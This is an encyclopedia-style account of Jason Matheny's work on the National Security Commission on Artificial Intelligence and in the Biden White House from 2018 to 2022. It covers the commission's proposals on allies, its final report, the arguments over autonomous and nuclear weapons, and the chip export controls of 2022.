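# Jason Matheny on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and in the Biden White House, 2018–2022

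## Matheny's appointment to the commission and his work on cooperation with allies

Jason Matheny, an economist by training, worked on US artificial intelligence (AI) policy between 2018 and 2022. In 2018 Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent, temporary body that advised Congress and the President and delivered its final report in March 2021. That month he moved to the White House, where he held three posts on technology and national security. In July 2022 he became president and chief executive of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that does much of its work for the federal government.

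Matheny came to security policy from public health. He was working on an HIV prevention programme in India when news broke that scientists had synthesised the polio virus in a test tube. Some of his colleagues had spent decades eradicating smallpox, and it now seemed a matter of time before someone rebuilt that virus in a basement. Matheny began reading about the risks of biotechnology and kept coming across the name of Andrew Marshall, director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. He emailed Marshall, unsure whether he had the right address, and Marshall replied with an invitation to meet. This led Matheny into national security, according to *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), a RAND profile from his first summer at RAND.

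Before he entered government, Matheny worked for Oxford University, the World Bank and the Center for Biosecurity, among others, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* on Congress's website. He then joined the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research funding agency of the US intelligence community, to work on better ways of detecting biological weapons. He later headed its Office of Anticipating Surprise and became the agency's director in 2015. He remained interested in catastrophic risks, and in 2022 he told RAND that he hoped history would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction, by ".00000001 percent or greater". In 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing, and he directed it while he sat on the commission.

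### How the commission came about and how it worked

On 20 March 2018, Elise Stefanik, a Republican member of the House from New York, introduced a bill to create a national commission on AI. Congress then created the commission through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, one of the annual laws that set US defence policy. At a hearing in September 2020, James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, said the commission's job was to find ways for the United States to develop AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" for its security and defence (House Armed Services Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021). The commissioners read "associated technologies" to include 5G networks, quantum computing and biotechnology.

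Leaders of six congressional committees nominated twelve of the 15 commissioners, and two cabinet secretaries nominated the other three. NSCAI published the full list:

| Source of the nomination | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| House Armed Services Committee | Eric Schmidt (chair), Eric Horvitz |
| Senate Armed Services Committee | Robert Work (vice chair), Katharina McFarland |
| House Intelligence Committee | Safra Catz, Steve Chien |
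| Senate Intelligence Committee | Jason Matheny, Chris Darby |
| House Energy and Commerce Committee | Mignon Clyburn, Andy Jassy |
| Senate Commerce Committee | José-Marie Griffiths, Ken Ford |
| Secretary of Defense | William Mark, Andrew Moore |
| Secretary of Commerce | Gilman Louie |

On nearly every committee, the Republican and Democratic leaders each picked one commissioner. Senator Richard Burr, the North Carolina Republican who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, picked Matheny, and Mark Warner, its senior Democrat, picked Darby. The committee oversees the intelligence agencies, whose research arm Matheny had run since 2015. Other commissioners came from business, including Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud division. Such ties later drew complaints.

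The commissioners began in small working groups. At a typical session, held at the Pentagon on 28 June 2019, Moore, Schmidt and Horvitz reviewed federal spending on AI research. They learned that the National Science Foundation had funded $165 million of proposals in 2018 and left another $190 million of highly rated ones unfunded. They concluded that the American lead in research was at risk sooner than people appreciated, and gave the staff assignments. NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020) summarizes this session and September 2019 meetings on military applications and on the workforce. Matheny is not on any of the three attendance lists, and the government redacted many of the points that the research group agreed on.

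These papers are public only because the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued. Judge Trevor McFadden ruled first that the commission had to answer freedom-of-information requests and later that it had to open its meetings, according to EPIC's *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting* (2020). The first open meeting, on 20 July 2020, ended in a unanimous vote on a set of recommendations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *National Security Commission on AI Votes Unanimously on Recommendations* (2020). The proposals on allies date from March 2020, so the commissioners settled them in closed meetings, and there is little evidence of which member argued for what.

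The law required only an initial and an annual report, but the commissioners had the legislative calendar in mind from early on. Notes that NSCAI (2020) released from its May 2019 plenary show that they planned to put any recommendations ready by November into the interim report, in time to influence the defence act for fiscal year 2021. The interim report of November 2019 contained 27 preliminary judgments. In March 2020 the commissioners decided to publish firm recommendations every quarter. They wrote in NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) that holding their ideas back for another year "will not serve the national interest". AI was changing quickly, the President had just sent Congress his budget request, and Congress was deciding what to authorise and fund for the following year.

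The tactic produced results quickly. The House put 11 provisions drawn from the first-quarter recommendations into its version of the 2021 defence bill. Most of these provisions dealt with hiring and training people with AI skills.

The commission divided its work into "lines of effort", each a subject area with its own commissioners. The March 2020 document has seven corresponding parts: research funding, use of AI in the Department of Defense, the workforce, chips and 5G, cooperation with allies, ethics, and an analysis of foreign threats that went to the government as a classified annex. By October the commission presented five numbered lines of effort, the fifth being international partnerships.

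### The proposals of March 2020

Matheny worked on cooperation with allies. He discussed it on 27 May 2020 on Eye on A.I., a podcast by the journalist Craig S. Smith, which billed the subject as "his line of effort" and the recommendations as those of "his group". He spoke about a senior government contact for AI, a working group with allies, and the need for war games. Smith adapted the interview for Forbes, and CSET drew attention to that version. Matheny publicly advocated these proposals in the interview, but it does not establish that he was their sole author. The written case for them was issued in the name of all 15 commissioners, and the reasons given below are theirs collectively.

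Matheny also had some contact with the subject through his other job, at CSET. In *Agile Alliances*, a CSET report on American alliances in AI, Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues (2020) thanked him, among others, for his insights. The report came out in February 2020, a month before the commission's own recommendations.

NSCAI wrote that the United States had no coherent framework for working with allies on AI in security matters. The Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had about 200 committees and working groups, according to the commission's interviews with officials in February 2020. But AI cooperation was still at an early stage, with "pockets of innovation" and no shared plan.

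As its first remedy, the commission recommended that the government name a National Security Point of Contact for AI "at the principal level", which in Washington usually means the head of a department or someone close to that rank, and urge allied governments to do the same. Each country would then have one official who could speak for all its departments, and the existing committees would have someone above them to set priorities. The commission did not say which office should house the post, which is a real omission because the coordinator's authority would depend heavily on that choice.

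Next, the new official would oversee an assessment of each ally's strengths in AI technologies and their uses, beginning with the Five Eyes and then taking in NATO and other allies. The Five Eyes were a convenient start because they already had agreements for sharing information and cooperating on technology, as well as strong researchers and companies. But the commissioners wrote that an exclusive focus on them "would be insufficient", and that they especially wanted partners who could contribute serious technology of their own. According to their chapter on chips, the most complex machines used in making advanced chips came from one Dutch company and two Japanese ones. Neither country belongs to the Five Eyes, so an assessment limited to that group would have missed these companies.

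The third step was a multilateral working group, which would use the assessment to write a plan. The commissioners wanted the plan to cover shared research priorities, experiments, agreements on data, common methods for testing AI systems, and technical standards for exchanging data, algorithms and sensor readings. The aim was interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together. Even without AI, an upgrade on one side can break the connection with the other. AI adds a dependence on data, and the commission thought allies would probably need a data-sharing framework, separate from commercial agreements, before they could connect their collection systems and the computers that process the results. It hoped countries could design their systems to be compatible from the start.

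The commission judged two existing efforts to work with allies on AI too weak. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center could host talks with allies but could not solve the larger problem by itself. The AI Strategic Challenge, a three-year Five Eyes programme, covered trustworthiness, international law and moving AI from the laboratory to troops, but it had no budget and relied on volunteers.

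The United States and its allies had no common analysis of how AI would change warfare and no way to test their ideas together. The remaining proposals, for the Department of Defense, addressed this problem. The commissioners were most concerned about battle networks, the systems that link sensors, commanders and weapons. Militaries now build these from commercial technology, so rivals can buy the same components, and whoever assembles the better network gains the advantage. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had concluded that the United States should add AI and autonomous systems to its networks. The commission complained that the country had been slow to do so. Allied networks also had to be compatible with American ones for the coalition to fight as one force.

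The Secretary of Defense should appoint a second point of contact, this one for developing military concepts and capabilities with allies. The Secretary should also host a series of AI war games and experiments, beginning with the Five Eyes, to find weaknesses in allied plans, equipment and decision-making before an enemy does. The Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence should run several pilot projects with Five Eyes partners over three years, some of them on cloud computing that the allies would share. The games would expose problems, the pilots would then test solutions, and the allies could base their common standards on the results.

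*Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an academic article from the same month, describes two sorts of obstacle to cooperation. The first is that AI needs so much data and money that allies struggle to share the burden and keep their systems compatible. The commission's working group and pilots directly addressed these problems. The second is that AI speeds up combat, which leaves allies less time to consult, and gives adversaries a tool for making them distrust one another. The commission had much less to offer here. Its war games would have examined how allies make decisions, but none of its proposals dealt with deliberate attempts to divide them.

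### What happened to the proposals

All of the proposals on allies were for the executive branch to carry out. The commission's chapter on allies, unlike its chapter on the workforce, included no specific amendments for Congress to pass. This may help explain why the provisions in the House bill focused so heavily on the workforce. The proposals on allies also depended on officials who were free to ignore them. In October 2020, the summary of progress on allies in NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) listed what the commission had proposed that year but did not mention any step the government had taken in response.

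By then they had widened their aims. Their second-quarter recommendations would have reoriented the State Department to lead coalitions of "free and open states" on emerging technology. Matheny returned to Eye on A.I. in August 2020 to discuss export controls, and again on 28 October to discuss coordinating AI development with NATO and making India the focus of American AI strategy in the Indo-Pacific, as a counter to China. India is neither in the Five Eyes nor a treaty ally of the United States, so this went beyond where the March proposals had started. The final report devoted a chapter to cooperation with like-minded countries.

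At a summit in May 2026, dozens of representatives of the Five Eyes militaries agreed to use AI in Project Arcadia, an effort to build superior information technology for deterring aggression, according to the Otago Daily Times' *DoW AI war project info 'delusional'*. The project somewhat resembles the compatible networks that Matheny's group wanted, but it came six years and two changes of administration later, so it is poor evidence that anyone was acting on the group's advice.

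## The commission's 2021 final report and the objections to it

On 1 March 2021 the commissioners voted on their final report in a public online meeting. They approved it unanimously and sent it to Congress and the President, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), a reprint of the commission's press release. However, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that Andrew Moore of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft abstained on chapters 2 and 11 because of perceived conflicts of interest.

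A government library catalogue lists Matheny by name as an author of Schmidt, Work and colleagues' 756-page *Final Report* (2021), but no statement by him about the report has turned up. Press accounts of the meeting quoted six other commissioners, and the four who explained the report to Congress on 12 March were Eric Schmidt, Robert Work, Mignon Clyburn and Gilman Louie. The positions below are therefore those of the commission as a body, and there is no evidence of which ones Matheny shaped.

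### The case for being "AI-ready" by 2025

The report has 16 chapters in two parts. Part I, "Defending America in the AI Era", covers threats, the armed forces, intelligence, government staff, the reliability of AI systems and civil liberties. Part II, "Winning the Technology Competition", covers research, education and immigration, patents, chips, export controls and diplomacy. According to the contents page of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, every chapter except the one on autonomous weapons comes with a "Blueprint for Action" with detailed steps for carrying out its recommendations.

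Schmidt and Work state the central claim in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*: "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." Schmidt, Work and colleagues' *Joint Written Testimony* (2021), which the four commissioners gave Congress, sets out the reasoning most clearly. It argues that a machine that perceives, judges and acts faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, civilian or military. China had the talent and ambition to overtake the United States in AI within a decade, the first threat to American technological predominance since the Second World War. AI was also making attacks cheaper, so that criminals and terrorists as well as states could use deepfakes and armed drones. Many of these attacks would come at machine speed, too fast for human defenders without AI.

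The commissioners concluded that the government needed to adopt AI quickly, and they thought it was failing to do so. Schmidt and Work wrote that the business leaders on the commission were the most frustrated, because they knew that large institutions could do it. The commission therefore called for the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

For the armed forces, this meant that troops would have basic digital skills, and the software and networks to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* uses targeting as an example. At present, data usually pass from a sensor through a series of people to a platform that can shoot. AI would automate some of the steps in between, and later systems would work more like a web, combining many sensors and weapons at once. The department would first have to build shared digital infrastructure,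 speed up its purchasing, and give up weapons unsuited to this kind of war. It would also have to keep its systems compatible with those of allies, the subject Matheny had worked on.

But "AI-ready" was a loose target. The commissioners let the department set its own performance goals by the end of 2021, so their definition contains no number that anyone could have checked in 2025.

### Research money and government talent

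The commissioners worried that AI research was moving into a handful of companies. Professors were leaving universities for industry, and the most advanced work needed more computing power than most universities could afford. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the blueprint for chapter 11, proposed to counter this with more federal money than civilian AI research had ever had. The table gives the main sums. The defence figure comes from Peterson's *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (2021).

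| Proposal | Sum |
|---|---|
| Civilian AI research across all agencies | $32 billion a year by fiscal year 2026, up from $1 billion in 2020 |
| National Technology Foundation, a new agency to turn research into usable technology | $20 billion a year by fiscal year 2026 |
| Defence AI research | $8 billion a year by 2025, up from about $1.5 billion |
| 30 more AI research institutes | $600 million in total |
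| Five-year awards for up to 100 leading researchers | About $125 million a year at their height |
| National AI Research Resource, shared computing and data for researchers | $30 million a year at first |

The rows overlap because part of the civilian money would pass through the new foundation. The civilian and defence totals add up to $40 billion, the figure that Schmidt and Work called a "modest down payment". To raise civilian funding from $1 billion to $32 billion, Congress would have had to double it in every budget from fiscal year 2022 to fiscal year 2026. Peterson pointed out that this went far beyond existing plans. The National AI Initiative Act, which Congress had enacted two months earlier, called for little more than $1 billion across three civilian agencies, with modest growth over five years.

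Congress provided about $3.3 billion for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2025, roughly a fifth of the $16 billion the plan required by then, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Private investment in American AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The surge in spending therefore came from the companies whose dominance had worried the commissioners.

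The commissioners regarded the shortage of people with digital skills as the greatest obstacle to being AI-ready, and they wanted three new bodies to address it. A Digital Service Academy would train future civil servants, much as the military academies train officers. A civilian reserve would bring in people from companies and universities, and a Digital Corps, modelled on the Army Medical Corps, would organise the technologists already in government. VentureBeat reported that the plan also included doubling the number of employment-based green cards and giving one to everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university.

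### Testing, AI safety and more general AI

The commissioners dealt with AI safety mainly in chapter 7. They took the chapter's key phrase, "justified confidence", from an international engineering standard, which holds that the more people depend on a system, the stronger their grounds for trusting it must be. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, NSCAI's summary of the chapter, said that current AI was often brittle at the limits of its competence, that those limits were hard to find in advance, and that enemies could attack the systems. It also acknowledged that scientists knew less about why and how AI systems fail than about the failures of people or ordinary software.

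The commissioners thought existing tests could not give the assurance needed. They asked for more research on robustness and on ways to see why a system reaches its results. They wanted engineers to build systems whose parts check the data they receive and pass on, with monitors to catch anomalies and "aggressive stress testing" before use. They also wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish and regularly update standards and measurements. They recommended that each important security agency and each armed service have a full-time official for responsible AI, and that staff have a way to raise concerns. Their reasons were largely practical. If AI systems failed unpredictably, commanders would not use them and Congress would not pay for them.

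Three organisations concerned with large-scale risks had asked for more than this in September 2020. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020) called for tests of autonomous systems to cover "tail risks", failures that are unlikely but catastrophic, such as mass casualties or a major escalation of a conflict. The organisations wanted faster testing to be allowed only in rare circumstances, and an outside body such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, to review the process. They objected to a line in the commission's interim report saying that technical hurdles must not "serve as excuses for inaction", because they feared that the Pentagon would reward speed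 over safety. They also wanted safety research to be a well-funded part of the new national AI institutes.

The commissioners accepted much of this, at least in outline. Their research priorities included methods to predict and control AI systems so that several working together would not produce unexpected harm, one of the three organisations' main worries. Those organisations had also asked the commission to bring pandemics into its main work, and in the final report it called for biosecurity to become a top priority of security policy. However, the headline recommendations of chapter 7 include neither a separate test for rare catastrophes nor the outside review of testing that the organisations proposed in their submission.

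The gap was wider on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The submission said that the possible arrival of such AI "in coming years or decades" deserved particular attention because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". The blueprint for chapter 11 lists "Toward more general AI" last among subjects for public funding. The entry covers common sense, learning without supervision, transferring knowledge between tasks, and "self-awareness, assessment, and control", but it gives no warning. In NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the commissioners wrote that AI's abilities had so far been narrow and fundamentally different from human ones. They also wrote that forecasting was difficult, since few people five years earlier had expected machines to write prose almost indistinguishable from a person's. That difficulty was a good reason to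 plan for more general AI as well as to fund research into it.

Biosecurity and catastrophic failures were both close to Matheny's own interests, but nothing connects him to these particular passages.

### Autonomous weapons and nuclear weapons

According to Just Security, a law and policy site, an autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention. The commissioners opposed a global ban. In NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, they judged that armies can use such weapons lawfully if the weapons are well designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. Once a person has approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the remaining steps alone. It must return for approval more often in settings where conditions change quickly, such as a city,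 than under the sea or in space.

The commissioners trusted the Pentagon's existing rules to ensure this. A 2012 directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment. Russia and China had published nothing comparable. The commissioners noted that Russia had sent poorly performing robotic ground vehicles into combat in Syria, and that a Chinese manufacturer advertised its Blowfish A3 drone as capable of autonomous lethal strikes.

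The commissioners gave several reasons against a treaty. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Verification would require foreign inspectors to examine the code inside weapons at short notice, which no military was likely to permit. Russian and Chinese promises would probably be "empty ones", so a ban would mostly restrain countries that obey the law. If some American allies signed and the United States did not, American and allied forces would find it harder to fight together. The commissioners were open to narrower, verifiable agreements in future.

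Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University who had studied military AI since the 1980s, argued the opposite in an interview that Hendrix (2021) published as *AI and National Security*. She denied that these weapons were inevitable, and about 30 countries already supported a ban. Her best argument is that a weapon can hit the chosen target precisely even when the choice of target was wrong. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs because those categories are stable and people can label millions of pictures, but "combatant" and "civilian" are harder to define and label, especially where fighters wear no uniform and live among the population.

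On civilian deaths, the commissioners wrote that misidentified targets are the leading cause of accidental attacks and that better recognition software could reduce them. They also feared that requiring human approval for every step would push commanders towards cruder, unguided weapons. The argument about recognition software works well enough for ships or tanks, but it does not answer Suchman's objection about people, because better image recognition does not settle whether the person in the picture is a lawful target. Just Security similarly complained that the commission should have looked harder at what the unpredictability of autonomous weapons means for civilians and international law.

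The commission recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, repeat this in the next Nuclear Posture Review (the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy), and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. American policy already required the President's explicit authorisation, so the declaration would not change it, but it might reduce other countries' fear of a surprise attack launched by a machine. Some of these proposals came from outside the commission. Klare (2021), in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, described a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts urged commission representatives to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and to propose talks with Russia and China. By his account, the report included all of the experts' recommendations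 in some form.

The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify this promise either. They had dismissed Russian and Chinese commitments on autonomous weapons but thought a commitment from the same governments on nuclear launch was worth having. They explained that countries might automate their launch systems only because they feared their rivals were doing so, in which case even an unverifiable assurance would help. They acknowledged that it would not help if a government automated its launch system because it trusted machines more than its own officers. The commissioners probably also treated the two commitments differently because a nuclear pledge restated existing American policy, while a weapons ban would have taken away something the Pentagon wanted.

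### Premises, business interests and secrecy

Suchman also argued more broadly that the commission never questioned its assumptions. She listed six, among them that security comes from military dominance, that dominance depends on AI, and that the United States is in an arms race with China. She said American military spending already equalled that of the next ten countries combined. She thought talk of an arms race helps create one by making investment look necessary. In her clearest example, the commissioners warned that AI would leave people too little time to make decisions in a war, then recommended more AI to cope with the problem.

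The commissioners would have replied that China was organised to win the competition whatever Americans called it, and that a defender who declined to use AI would lose. They also addressed the risk of escalation, proposing talks with Russia and China on how AI might destabilise a crisis, and allied standards for testing weapons. These measures were meant to make the competition safer, but Suchman was asking whether it could be slowed, and the commissioners gave that question little attention. She also described AI as essentially data analysis with a mystifying name. That was already an exaggeration in 2021 and is much harder to defend now, though her argument about targets does not depend on it.

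She also disputed the commission's independence. Its members included senior figures from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and from universities with large Pentagon contracts, all of whom stood to gain from more spending on AI. Schmidt had called them "a representative team of America". The commissioners defended themselves by saying that Congress and the executive branch had nominated them, that they worked across party lines, and that they had consulted widely. The abstentions by Moore and Horvitz were a further safeguard, but a weak one. Chapter 11 proposed that the national computing resource should use private companies' technology and avoid the high start-up costs of a government data centre, which would have meant business for cloud providers. VentureBeat named only Moore and Horvitz as abstaining, although Andy Jassy's Amazon and Safra Catz's Oracle also sold cloud computing.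 These interests don't make the proposal wrong, since renting computing power may well have been cheaper, but a commission with fewer members from cloud companies would have been better placed to recommend it.

EPIC, which had sued the commission, objected to its secrecy. In the *Preface* to the final report, the commissioners named transparency as one of their two guiding principles. They cited five public meetings totalling about 15 hours, more than 2,500 pages released under freedom-of-information requests, and more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They did not mention EPIC's lawsuit. By the end, the commission was open enough that Klare, for example, could read and criticise a draft two months before the vote. But this openness came too late for many of the commission's early positions, including those on allies.

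Civil liberties groups had a different objection, about the timing of safeguards. The commissioners recommended public reporting on the government's use of AI, a means of redress for people harmed by it, and a task force to study privacy and civil rights. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union told VentureBeat that the protections should come before intelligence agencies and the military deployed the systems widely. His concern was more pressing because the commission wanted those systems in general use within four years.

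### What became of three proposals

In the defence act for fiscal year 2021, Congress had already ordered a task force to draw up a plan for the National AI Research Resource. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot version in January 2024. The need remains, and the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, later described a shortage of advanced computing for academic research and a widening gap as a result. The commissioners had first proposed $30 million a year, a small sum for the problem they had described and less than a thousandth of their target for civilian AI research.

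The Digital Service Academy made less progress. In October 2021 GAO gathered technology chiefs from across the government and outside experts to discuss what such an academy might look like. GAO's *Digital Services* outlines a degree-granting institution that would design its courses around agencies' needs and require its graduates to work for the government for a period. There is no sign that Congress has created one. The U.S. Digital Corps, a more modest federal fellowship, graduated 71 fellows in the summer of 2026, its largest class so far, and 87 per cent of them were staying on in full-time government roles, according to Kuang (2026), in *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort*. Despite its name, it is neither the academy nor the corps of serving technologists that the commission had in mind.

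The commission's recommendation on human control of nuclear weapons made the most progress. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use, as the commission had asked. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping of China met in Peru and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi's agreement was a change, because the commissioners had reported in 2021 that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were hesitant to promise this. The joint affirmation was a political statement with no means of verification, and Russia was not a party to it. The commissioners had been especially concerned about Russia because, according to public reports, it had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate the authorisation of a nuclear launch.

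## The White House posts of 2021–2022

Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021, within days of the commission's vote on its final report. CSET, which he had just left, announced his three posts. He became a deputy assistant to the president, with two further jobs: coordinator for technology and national security on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC), and deputy director for national security in the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP).

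### What the posts involved

The first title, deputy assistant to the president, was mainly a rank in the second tier of White House staff, below assistants to the president such as the national security adviser. The other two titles placed Matheny in the NSC and OSTP. The NSC brings together departments such as State, Defense and Commerce, works through their disagreements on foreign and security policy, and prepares decisions for the President. OSTP advises the President on science and technology and helps set research priorities for the agencies that fund science.

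Many technology questions concern both OSTP and the NSC. Rules on researchers' foreign ties, for example, affect universities and the agencies that fund them, but much of the evidence for such rules comes from the intelligence agencies. This is probably why one person held both posts. The biosecurity specialist Gerald Epstein had earlier held a similar joint position, as OSTP's assistant director for national security and the NSC's senior director for science and technology, according to the National Academies' *Speaker Biographies* (2021).

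The commission's final report had proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President, to write a national technology strategy and weigh security, economic and scientific aims against one another. A new assistant to the president would run it from day to day. Biden did not create the council. Matheny held posts in both security and science, which met part of the commission's concern, but he ranked a step below the proposed assistant and had no economic post in the White House.

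The White House still has no such council. In late 2026 its AI portfolio formally belongs to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom President Trump named AI czar on 4 October. The investor David Sacks gave up that role earlier that year. Clayton leads a "Super Intelligence Force" that includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The force draws on several agencies, as the commission's council would have. It focuses on using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026).

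It is less clear how much Clayton controls in practice. For eight months Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had directed the departments working on AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. Whisnant (2026) reported in *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles* that Trump then replaced her with Stephen Miller from 9 November. The commission had wanted a standing body partly to make technology policy depend less on who held which job.

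### Research security, critical technologies, biosecurity and quantum computing

Matheny knew these subjects well, having served on White House committees on AI, biosecurity, high-performance computing and quantum information science, and co-led the 2016 federal AI research plan. There is little public record of his work in the Biden White House.

One of his first engagements was a meeting of the National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable, an advisory group chartered by Congress. He was due to describe the administration's outlook on science and technology issues involving China, according to CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021). His OSTP colleague Aaron Miles was to discuss a memorandum setting research security requirements across federal agencies, which Trump had issued six days before leaving office. The new administration had not yet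 said whether it would change the memorandum. It later kept the memorandum and in January 2022 published guidance on how agencies should apply it, including what researchers must disclose about foreign funding and positions.

Matheny was listed as a speaker at a National Academies meeting on 10 August 2021 about how to protect critical technologies without closing off American research. The programme gave his OSTP title as deputy director for national security and international affairs, slightly broader than the one announced in March. In February 2022 the White House published an updated list of critical and emerging technologies to guide agencies in deciding what to promote and protect. The list named 19 fields, including AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum information.

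OSTP and the NSC published a pandemic preparedness plan in September 2021 that called for about $65 billion over seven to ten years for vaccines, treatments, tests and early warning. In May 2022 Biden signed a memorandum on quantum computers, which could break much of the encryption that protects government and commercial data if they become powerful enough. He directed agencies to begin moving to encryption methods that would resist them, with the goal of removing as much of the risk as feasible by 2035.

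The subjects of these documents closely match Matheny's posts, and the pandemic plan also matches the interest that first brought him into security work. But the President, interagency committees and the heads of offices issued them, so they do not show whether he drafted them, commented on them or had little to do with them.

### From the commission's chip proposals to the rules of October 2022

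The evidence is better on the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, begins its account with the first Trump administration. In 2019 that administration barred the Chinese company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. The ban had little effect, because companies argued that goods shipped from other countries were not American exports.

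In 2020 officials turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export law to goods made anywhere with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines or software, so the government could stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from supplying Huawei, even though the chips never entered the United States.

Analysts outside the administration saw that the same tool could protect the American lead in AI. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China that they had found "a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain" and that Trump's officials had shown how to use it. In its final report, the commission proposed that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly refuse most licences for selling China the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. It hoped this would keep China at least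 two generations behind in chipmaking.

The commission was much milder on the chips themselves. It wanted exporters of high-end AI chips to certify that buyers would not use them for human rights abuses and to report any chips they sold to China, but it did not propose stopping those sales.

CSET, under Matheny, was working on the same problem. Its scholars Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports urging the United States and its allies to tighten control over chips and chipmaking equipment. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside the administration on these policies. Matheny himself discussed export controls on the podcast Eye on A.I. in August 2020, two years before the rules appeared, while he was both a commissioner and CSET's director. But the detailed proposals came from the commission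 as a body and from CSET's scholars.

By 2021 Buchanan, Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and Matheny were all in the administration, at the NSC and OSTP. The team had instructions to work on controls for chipmaking equipment as early as the presidential transition. With support from national security adviser Jake Sullivan, it then extended the plan to AI chips and to foreign companies that might sell them to China. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow, and Sullivan described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies.

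The plan also influenced policy on Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops massing near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the United States would use the foreign direct product rule against China but not Russia. The United States applied the rule to Russia immediately after the invasion in February 2022.

Biden had approved the China controls by early 2022, so the main decision fell within Matheny's time in the White House. Publishing them took longer, partly because talks with the Dutch and Japanese were slow. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. A former official said the exercises made it clearer that the government needed to act quickly, though they did not cause the policy. That month the government told the chip designer Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell its leading AI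 chips, the A100 and H100, to China.

On 16 September Sullivan said in a speech that staying "a couple of generations ahead" was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Eighteen months earlier, the commission had asked for a lead of two generations.

The Commerce Department issued the rules on 7 October 2022, after Matheny had left for RAND. They covered chips that exceeded set limits on both calculating power and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. The second limit mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips working together. The rules also covered equipment for Chinese factories making advanced processors and memory, and required Americans to get a licence before helping those factories. The department would by default deny applications to export the restricted goods to China.

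The rules therefore took the commission's basic idea but went well beyond its proposals, stopping the sale of leading AI chips. The commissioners had wanted the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to act together from the start, but the United States imposed the rules before its allies had agreed to join. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at Commerce, called this a "down payment" that showed allies America had "skin in the game". The Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow in January 2023, although their restrictions remained looser in places.

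### Who deserves the credit

Most former officials who discuss who wrote the controls credit Chhabra. He was the NSC's senior director for technology when the work began and later held Matheny's former title of coordinator. Several of them told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls and secured the cooperation of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. A former Commerce official said Chhabra "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in".

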